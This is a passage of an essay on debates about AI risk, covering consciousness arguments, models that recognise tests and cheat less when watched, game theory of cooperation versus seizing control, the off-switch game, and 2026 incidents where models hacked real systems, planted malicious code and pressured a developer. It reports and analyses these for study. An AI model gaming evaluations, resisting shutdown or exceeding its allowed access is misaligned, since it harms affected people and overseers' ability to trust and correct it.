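Bostrom had tried to keep this question out of his book. He called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia" (felt experiences, such as the feeling of pain). In a footnote, he wrote that whether a machine could have "true intentionality", or thoughts that are really about something, seemed irrelevant to his concerns. MIRI pointed out that Searle mentioned neither passage.

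The first reply came from Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist who had once objected to the story about smiley faces. He wrote it on 20 September 2014, before the cover date of Searle's issue. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, Hibbard (2014) thought Searle had things backwards, because the danger of AI is in its behaviour. He pointed out that Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, though nobody had suggested that the cars might be malicious.

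The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made the most careful reply, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* He did not believe the Chinese Room argument, but he accepted it for the sake of discussion and tried to show that Searle's reassurance still did not follow. Searle had admitted that a computer program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A person can form a new desire, such as a desire to wipe out humanity, and act on it, so the duplicate must be able to form some internal state with the same effect on its behaviour. Häggström called this state a z-desire, after the zombies of philosophy, which act exactly like people but feel nothing. Searle can insist that a z-desire to wipe out humanity is not a real desire, but it leads to the same actions.

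Häggström's other example was a chess program, which does not require copying a brain. The program scores each position using numbers that it adjusts by playing many fast games against itself. Suppose these adjustments give a high score to certain positions in which both rooks stand on the c-file, one of the board's eight columns. The program will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. It has formed a z-desire for doubled rooks because they help with its z-desire to win. Arthur Samuel had allowed for "subsidiary intentions" of this kind in 1960. Even if the program does not really want anything, its opponent faces the same moves.

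Torres answered Shermer and Chorost with the example of a bulldozer that wrecks a city after someone wedges the throttle forward with a shoe. The example is weak because Chorost had said that an unfeeling AI could not fight off human resistance, and this bulldozer does not steer around a roadblock. Torres also borrowed a better example from Häggström, a heat-seeking missile, which turns when its target turns. The chess program is better still, because it keeps finding ways to win against someone who is trying hard to stop it.

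These replies do not answer Pinker, who never said that goals require feelings. Muehlhauser (2015), in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, filed the reply to Searle under "consciousness confusion" and the replies to Pinker and Shermer under "malevolence confusion". Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but he left out instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine has a reason to seek power even if its only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Hawking made a similar point on Reddit when he contrasted malice with competence.

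Searle could have made a better argument than the one he published. Perhaps nothing can become intelligent enough to outwit humanity without being conscious, so unconscious machines would always be too limited to threaten us. Bensinger conceded in his MIRI post that nobody could rule this out, because we do not know what consciousness is for or whether it is a side effect of something else.

Advances in AI since then have made it less plausible that a machine must be self-aware to become superintelligent. In 2021, a reader of the blogger Scott Alexander argued that narrow AI would never lead to superintelligence because "There's no becoming self aware in the algorithms." Alexander replied, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, that computers without self-awareness could already beat people at chess, Go and StarCraft and write decent essays. He expected them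 to go on to do whatever else people thought required self-awareness. He also cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. Alexander wrote that a critic could prove from the blueprints that nothing in the submarine swims, and it could still fire a nuclear missile at them.

If the successful programs are conscious after all, then engineers can produce consciousness without trying to, and it no longer offers any protection.

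Searle's review continued to trouble some people who took AI risk seriously. In July 2022, Forumite (2022) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum in *Searle vs Bostrom* whether Bostrom had ever replied to it, because if Searle was right, many of them were wasting a lot of time and energy.

### What "aware" can mean

People on both sides used one word for several different things. Searle was writing about felt experience, which a thing has if it is like something to be that thing, as it presumably is for a dog but not for a brick.

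"Self-aware" can also mean having a model of oneself as one of the things in the world. A robot vacuum cleaner that tracks its position and returns to its charger before the battery runs out has a crude self-model, but hardly anyone believes it feels anything.

AI researchers more often discuss situational awareness, which is a model's working knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. The term applies whether or not the model has feelings. This knowledge might include the fact that it is a language model, that a particular company trained it, and that its current task looks like a test.

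Bostrom's argument requires a machine with some self-model and some situational awareness, but not felt experience. Häggström's chess program never tries to stop anyone from switching off the computer, because it represents only the 64 squares of the board and not the computer it runs on. To protect itself deliberately, a machine has to represent itself as something that people could switch off. If those people are watching, it also needs a rough model of what they can see and how they would respond. The chess program is a good answer to Searle because it shows that pursuing a goal doesn't require feelings, but it isn't evidence that a machine would resist its owners.

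ValeT's prediction seems more plausible if "aware" means having a self-model. If a capable machine has a self-model and a goal it could not achieve after being shut down, we can reasonably expect it to take its own survival into account. koeselitz may have been right that calculation never amounts to felt experience, but a machine could still calculate that someone was about to unplug it.

A machine can do some kinds of damage without being aware. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million, according to MIRI. If interrupted attempts earned lower scores, training could also give a machine something like a habit of avoiding interruptions, without the machine representing itself.

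### Models that recognise a test

Researchers can't measure felt experience directly, but they can measure situational awareness, because it affects what a model writes and does. They have particularly studied evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. A crude version existed long before today's models. Alexander mentioned an experimental program that learned to recognise its test environment, behaved well there, and misbehaved again when it was put to use.

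In December 2026, the British government's testers reported a much more sophisticated case in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 per cent of runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The same report says OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

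A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic tried to count the cases in which this suspicion affected the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed records of its tests, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of records, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing on whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

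Suppose a model cheats on half of its tasks when it believes they are real and never cheats when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, testers will see it cheat in half of the remaining 4 per cent, or 2 per cent of all runs. They would see the same rate from a model that cheats on one task in fifty whether or not it is being tested. Testers could not tell the two apart from these results, though the first would cheat 25 times as often in real use. AISI's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like the first model, because a model can consider that something might be a test without being sure of it or acting differently. But testers now have to rule this out, which they did not have to do with the chess programs of 2014.

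One small experiment suggests that the concern is real. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, peralice added a line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
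| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model hardly reacted, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. A more innocent explanation is that the extra line may have worked partly as a clearer instruction, like the stricter rules in Kouremetis's tests, because it hints at what the testers care about.

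Other results in the same post are harder to explain that way. Across a set of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it also exploited accidental flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and is mainly better at avoiding obvious bait. This makes the low cheating rate that Gray Swan measured for Fable 5.2 harder to interpret.

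Models also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet.

Bad information does not always explain the models' behaviour, though. During a separate AISI exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that real people used, and pressured a developer through fake accounts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked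 in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says that nothing is real. That seems right, because it is convenient for a model to conclude that it is only in a test when that conclusion lets it finish its task.

Newer models behaved better when researchers repeated these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe."

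Readers who thought awareness would change something were right in one sense, because a machine that knows its situation is harder to check, whether or not it feels anything.

### What people believe about felt experience

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults chosen to represent the public. It defines subjective experience as having a point of view from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain. The table gives the median answers.

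| Chance that AI systems have subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The average answers for 2024 were much higher, at about 12 per cent for researchers and 16 per cent for the public, because a minority thought it fairly likely that such systems already existed. When Dreksler and colleagues asked other respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, the median in both groups was 2050. That question had no "never" option, so it probably made people sound more confident than they were.

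The two groups disagreed more about what a machine could do without feelings. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. The researchers considered the same list of abilities, and no more than half of them thought subjective experience was necessary for any given one. The public's view is closer to the argument Searle could have used, that unfeeling machines will always be limited.

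Fifty-nine per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. Ten years after ValeT's comment, many people still linked feeling with danger, including many who build AI. We cannot tell from the answers why. Some respondents may have imagined a machine that resents its owners, and others may have had the more sensible worry that people would hesitate to switch off something that could suffer.

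AI researchers are not experts on consciousness, and their forecasts are mainly evidence that the question is unsettled in their field. The median respondent in each group gave a 60 per cent chance that we could tell whether an AI system had subjective experience.

Bensinger thought in 2015 that the one obvious consequence of discovering that a machine was conscious would be moral, because people would have to consider its happiness. Some developers now treat this as a practical matter. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the document Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2 includes an assessment of the model's welfare. Asking a model how it feels does not settle much, because it learned to talk about feelings from the writing of people who have them.

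## Would a superintelligence find it better to cooperate?

A machine with no feelings and a strange goal might still have good reasons to treat people well. LoopyByteloose and the other readers who hoped for this gave hardly any reasons. Economists and game theorists have better ones, which depend only on the machine gaining more from peace than from conflict, not on its being kind or on intelligence bringing morality.

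### Why cooperation might pay

The usual way to study this is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect (cheat). If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

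Playing repeatedly changes this. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a player who defects now might be punished later. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs that would play the game against one another many times. The winner was a very simple program called tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Tit for tat can never outscore the opponent it is playing, since it defects only after the opponent has. It won because it got so many opponents to cooperate, while programs that tried to exploit others tended to provoke retaliation. If a selfish program a few lines long does best by cooperating, a superintelligence ought to be able to work that out.

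Robin Hanson, the economist whom Brundage cited, had a different reason to doubt that one machine would rule everyone. Reviewing Bostrom's book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he asked how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could innovate faster than the rest of the world put together. In his view, "intelligence" just means being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of separate parts that people improve one at a time. He compared the idea of a single project taking over to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging an industry by himself. Of the few dozen reviews Hanson had found, only two mentioned this problem, both on Goodreads.

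Hanson expected superintelligence to arrive gradually and in many places, based partly on research showing that most innovation consists of many small steps (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*). A writer for Econlib (2013) was sceptical about superintelligence in general but agreed with him on this point. If no machine can get far ahead, each must keep dealing with the others, much as Axelrod's programs did.

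In an online discussion of myths about AI risk, one reader argued that intelligence is social. In this reader's view, people think in concepts that they constantly take apart and rebuild in conversation, so inventions come from humanity as a whole, and each brain is one node in a network. A single node with an IQ of 10,000 would therefore not become very powerful. Someone asked in reply why an AI should be only one node, when two programs on a home computer can talk to each other. The first reader conceded that a "city" of AIs could outcompete people, but thought it would need too much hardware. That was a reasonable doubt at the time, but companies now run many copies of the same model at once.

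Copies are also a problem for Hanson's argument. A million copies that share a goal and can coordinate may behave like one very large agent, so his argument depends on how many different goals there are. So far, several developers remain in the field, and no project has left all the others behind in the way Bostrom feared. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), for example, compares models from seven developers.

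Even if Hanson is right, many machines could keep one another in check and still leave little room for people. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, under rulers who are unlikely to be much like us.

### When seizing control pays better

Whether players do better by cooperating in a repeated game depends on how much they care about the future. We assume that a point in the next round is worth only a fraction of a point now, either because the player is impatient or because the game might end first, and we call this fraction the weight on the next round. We also assume that after one betrayal both players defect forever, which is harsher than tit for tat but makes the arithmetic easier.

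Cheating then gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). With a weight of 0.5, the later rounds together count as 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 full round. The gain and the loss are then equal, so cooperating is at least as good as cheating if the weight is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Now suppose one player can take permanent control by betraying the other, who can then no longer retaliate. The winner gets 5 points now and W points in every later round, so the threshold becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − W).

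| Points per round after the betrayal | Weight needed for cooperation to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 (the other player retaliates) | 0.5 |
| W = 2 | 0.67 |
| W = 4 | Cooperation never pays |

When W = 4, the formula gives a threshold of 2, which the weight cannot reach because its maximum is 1. The winner gains 2 points at once and another point in every later round. Patience normally helps cooperation, but here it weakens the case for it, because a patient machine cares more about those later points. Cooperation stops being worthwhile once W reaches 3, where the winner does as well alone as it did with a partner.

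Axelrod's programs met repeatedly, had the same moves available and could always retaliate, and none could delete an opponent from the tournament. His result is good evidence about players in similar conditions, but a superintelligence might be dealing with people who are much weaker than it is and would get no second chance. A more intelligent machine might well understand the benefits of cooperation better, but it would probably also be better at managing without us, which raises W.

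### What people would have to sell

A machine that does better by trading with people than by replacing them has a low W. Economists have an old argument, called comparative advantage, that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 100 units of product A or 100 units of product B, while a person can make 1 A or 2 B. To make one B, the AI has to give up one A, but the person gives up only half an A. If the person makes 2 B and sells them to the AI for 1.5 A, both are better off. The person has 1.5 A at the end of the hour instead of 1, and the AI gives up 1.5 A for the 2 B instead of the 2 A it would have given up to make them itself.

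But the AI will never pay more than 2 A for those 2 B, because at that price it might as well make them itself. The person can therefore earn at most 2 A an hour, however rich the AI becomes. If food, housing and heating cost 3 A an hour, the trade benefits both of them, but the person cannot live on it. Horses could still pull carts after the lorry arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay.

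The AI does not gain much either. Even at the lowest price the person would accept, it saves only 1 A an hour. If the land and energy that support the person could run another copy of the AI for one minute in every hour, that copy would make about 1.7 A in that minute.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more hopeful about comparative advantage, but they see the same difficulty. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it should pay people to look after its servers, because human labor doesn't use chips and the AI can spend the computing time it saves on finding primes. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it would do better to take it all and "let humans starve in the dark."

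### Legal rights for AI

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could make cooperation more likely. They consider AI systems that have somewhat different goals from ours and might be able to defeat us, but couldn't be sure of it. Under present law, such a system is property, and its owner may delete it whenever a better one comes along. The AI therefore has a reason to attack before that happens, and people have a reason to shut it down before it attacks. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 0.

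With these numbers, giving the AI a right not to be shut down could work as a remedy. People would still exploit the AI and keep 3,500, but they would leave it 1,500, which is better than the 1,000 it could expect from a war. But if a surprise attack brings in 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement fails. People would have to leave the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from fighting, so they would keep less than 2,999. They could get 3,000 by leaving it alone, but then it would attack them. The AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise, since people would have to give up every point it received.

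Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. An AI could then develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time for its own goal. Each small trade earns each side 3 points. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack, so both do better by staying at peace.

That calculation values a point in the distant future the same as a point today. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that if the players cared less about the future, this would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is wrong, because if the players value each trade at 0.999 times the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000 points today, and extra trades can never raise the total to 5,000. The multiplier has to be above 0.9994. This is less demanding than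 it sounds, because trades can be frequent. With one trade a day, the AI has to value a gain a year from now at a little over 80 per cent of the same gain today.

A more serious problem is that the attacker in Salib and Goldstein's model collects 5,000 points and the game ends, while traders keep getting richer. A real winner could go on producing things. If it earned even 3 points a round by itself, attacking would stay ahead of trading however many rounds of trade were possible. They accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could win with little loss to itself and had no use for people. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AI systems considered for rights are that powerful.

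They also accept that rights would let an AI grow rich and perhaps become that powerful. So they would combine the rights with duties, such as not improving itself without human oversight, and would not give it a general right to privacy or to copy itself. They think a court could enforce these duties only once the AI has property and contracts that the court can take away. Even then, peace would depend on trust, because in their model a side that expects to be attacked still does best by attacking first.

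Salib and Goldstein support their case with research on people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. Israelis who took part in an experiment that gave them Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But these groups could not easily have done without each other, or defeated each other without serious losses. Salib and Goldstein also quote a historian on the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all the assets of its victims, many of them merchants whom it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. The Inquisition did this even though it tended to stifle Portuguese trade in general.

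Their main legal precedent is the corporation, which is not human but can already make contracts, own property and sue. In *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, aubilenon had instead used corporations as an example of amoral power. Both descriptions are fair. Corporations usually keep their contracts, but they still need human workers and customers.

### Do language models cooperate?

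Researchers have recently repeated Axelrod's tournaments with language models as players. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) tested models against 240 established strategies. The models did as well as the best of these, and sometimes better. When an opponent changed its strategy, they adapted within a few rounds.

Affonso looked more closely at how often models cooperate, testing 25 of them on 38 games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. He gave them the rules as ordinary text, with letters such as J and F in place of "cooperate" and "defect", and told them there would be exactly ten rounds. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The other nine, leading models at the time, played only against fixed strategies. The table shows how often three of the models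 cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

| Model | Overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 3% |

For comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma only once.

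The last round matters most for the question about superintelligence, because nobody can punish a player who defects then. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. A player would behave this way if it cooperated only because it expected to benefit later. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most last rounds. Affonso suggests that training may have led Claude to value cooperation for its own sake, but admits that Claude may not have applied the reasoning that leads other players to defect. Someone who saw only the first nine rounds could easily have thought the two models cooperated for the same reason.

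There was no sign that better models are generally more cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over several generations. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Models from different companies were much more alike in games that test coordination and strategic thinking. These results count against the idea that cooperation comes automatically with intelligence, and suggest that developers can influence it.

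*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested three smaller models and divided the players into competing groups. Two of the models, Qwen3 and Phi4, needed both repeated meetings and rivalry between groups to keep cooperating. The third, Cogito, was more cooperative overall, possibly because it understood the game less well. The study is small, but the effect of rivalry is not very comforting, because if AI systems saw themselves as one group and people as another, rivalry might make them cooperate better with one another and not with us.

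All these results come from text games played for points, and the nine leading models in Affonso's study played each combination of game and opponent only once. No model could take control permanently in any of the prisoner's dilemmas, so we can infer little from them about what a model would do if it could.

### A world in which the readers would be right

LoopyByteloose's optimism would be justified in a world with many AI systems that had different goals and roughly equal strength, where the others would oppose any system that tried to seize power. People would also need to have something to offer these systems, either work worth more than the cost of keeping them alive or property the systems would rent. Someone whose labour was worth almost nothing could live on the income from owning a power station, as long as the courts still protected human property.

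People would also need some way to make an attack harmful to the AIs that launched it. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs far more than it would hurt people. The system would only have to be likely enough to work that AIs would expect to lose more than they gained by attacking.

Even if people achieved all this, the terms might be poor. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20 per cent of the world's resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent, such as an equal split. But if the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, the AI could expect about 98 per cent from fighting, and people could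 not bargain for more than about 2 per cent. In a much richer world, 2 per cent might be enough for everyone to live well. That outcome would also be close to the comfortable zoos that one Straight Dope participant had expected at worst.

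## Could people simply switch it off or keep it isolated?

People's bargaining power with a superintelligence depends partly on whether they can still turn it off. In 2014, InfidelZombie suggested on MetaFilter that people could pull the plug. Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) similarly quoted the computer scientist Steve Omohundro as saying that when nervous onlookers ask roboticists about safety, a common answer is "We can always unplug it!" In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, thought that people would notice a dangerous AI and start turning off computers. Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears* reported that he imagined those people racing to the last computer against an AI that was copying itself from machine to machine, but dismissed the scenario as "a movie."

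### A reason to stay switched on

Omohundro had already answered the roboticists in March 2008, at a conference in Memphis. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he uses the example of a chess-playing robot because it sounds harmless. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen is very bad by the robot's own goal. A robot that can foresee the consequences of its actions will therefore try to prevent it, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. The same reasoning works for almost any other goal, which is why survival is one of the sub-goals in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Omohundro also expected the robot to copy itself onto other machines and to treat any barrier its designers put up as another problem to solve.

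In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, but that members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed that economics doesn't describe intelligence. He allowed for a few odd exceptions to the argument, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), published by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, objects that a chess program searches only through chess moves, and its goal means nothing outside them. More computing power will give it better moves, but never a plan to guard its power cable. This is true of chess programs, but an AI agent that can run commands on a computer searches through a much larger set of actions, some of which could affect the program meant to stop it.

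Loquat, the Slate Star Codex reader who doubted that a paperclip program could scheme its way to power unnoticed, argued that its owners should become suspicious as soon as it tried to learn psychology or hacking, since running a factory requires neither. This test would work well for software built to do one job. But companies now start with a general model that has already learned about psychology and hacking from its training text, and only then give it a job, so the test would flag every model they sell.

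### The off-switch game

Omohundro's robot resists being switched off because it has no doubt about its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Stuart Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley asked whether a robot with doubts would behave differently. Their robot wants whatever is best for a particular person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or press the switch.

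Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Being off is worth 0.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for the person's decision | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Acting is worth E[U], the average value of U, while waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person will stop the action whenever U is negative. Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting. The robot gains 4 points by leaving the switch alone, since the person will press it only to prevent a mistake.

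If the robot is certain that U is +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10. Then even a tiny chance that the person will press the switch by mistake makes it better to disable the switch.

The result assumes that the robot is trying to serve the person, that asking has no downside, and that the person knows what is good for them and chooses accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves pointed out that the last assumption can fail, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also showed that making a robot as unsure as possible about what people want is no solution, because such a robot isn't much use to them.

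If the person in the example gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is still better than acting as long as e is below 0.4. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.01. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot does better to defer only if the person makes mistakes less often than the robot would by acting alone. This is a problem for anyone hoping to control a superintelligence, which would probably expect to make fewer mistakes than we do.

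The main published criticism of the game, by the philosopher Sven Neth, centres on human error. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, and the assistant treats every value in that range as equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer has more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of being misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. Her answer could mislead because she lies or deceives herself about what she wants, or because the assistant mishears her.

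Neth argues that letting a machine overrule someone who is probably mistaken, as the car should overrule the toddler, looks sensible only when the machine started with reasonable beliefs about what people want. The game was attractive because the machine would always let people correct it, so designers would not have to specify human wishes correctly. If the machine defers only when it has suitable starting beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth also points out that a machine designed to give extra weight to the worst case might sometimes prefer not to learn what people want.

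Even a person who never makes mistakes may lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. The code is written for either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version is running. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. Under the example's scoring, an assistant that always waits for permission averages 1 point, while one that runs old code without asking and waits only with new code averages 1.75. So an assistant with no aims except the user's own will sometimes bypass the switch. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the user everything it sees, but letting it say only a little can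 make it defer less often than if it could say nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also conceded that a robot with another way to learn what people want might disable its off switch, learn what they want, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that a machine's deference depends on where it gets its information as well as on how sure it is.

The game shows that an intelligent machine can have a reason to leave its off switch alone, which Omohundro's argument might lead us to doubt. It doesn't show that any existing machine has that reason. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the calculations in the game. In some tests, models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced, though Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that the testers' instructions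 practically invited them to.

### Keeping it off the internet

If a machine might resist, the obvious precaution is to isolate it. Urban took this precaution for granted in his story about Turry. In the Wait But Why version, every AI company follows a rule against internet access, but Turry's makers break it because their competitors are close behind.

Real companies never adopted such a rule. They sold language models as online services, then gave them tools to search the web, run programs, and work with customers' email and files. They did this for much the same reason as Turry's engineers. A connected system is far more useful than an isolated one, and a company that refuses to connect its system will lose customers to one that does.

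Developers still isolated AI models mainly for testing, and in 2026 even that isolation failed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Nine days later Anthropic began to disclose break-ins by its Claude models, but these happened because a faulty set-up had left the models' hacking exercises connected to the internet. An outside partner had built the exercises, in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine.

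Anthropic published its fuller assessment in September. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords or keys leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

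In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and pursuing the task recklessly. It found no sign of goals beyond the exercise, agents working together, or attempts to escape oversight. It also believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That supports the readers who wanted to keep AI in a box, but the people responsible for isolating these models had unknowingly failed to do so.

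They were also slow to notice. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after missing it in a search of about 141,000 records. The models hadn't tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic later tested its newer monitoring systems on the incidents. Those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. Schmidt and Loquat were too confident that people would notice, at least with the monitoring that companies had in early 2026.

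Testers sometimes give a model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that they did so in the British government's exercise that summer, in which Mythos 5 pressured a developer through fake accounts.

### Software without a body

Newspapers often illustrated the warnings with armed robots, so it was natural to object that a program has no body to act with. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* answers that a superintelligence would need only an internet connection. It could make money on financial markets and get people to do physical work for it, by paying or tricking them, without their knowing whom they were working for.

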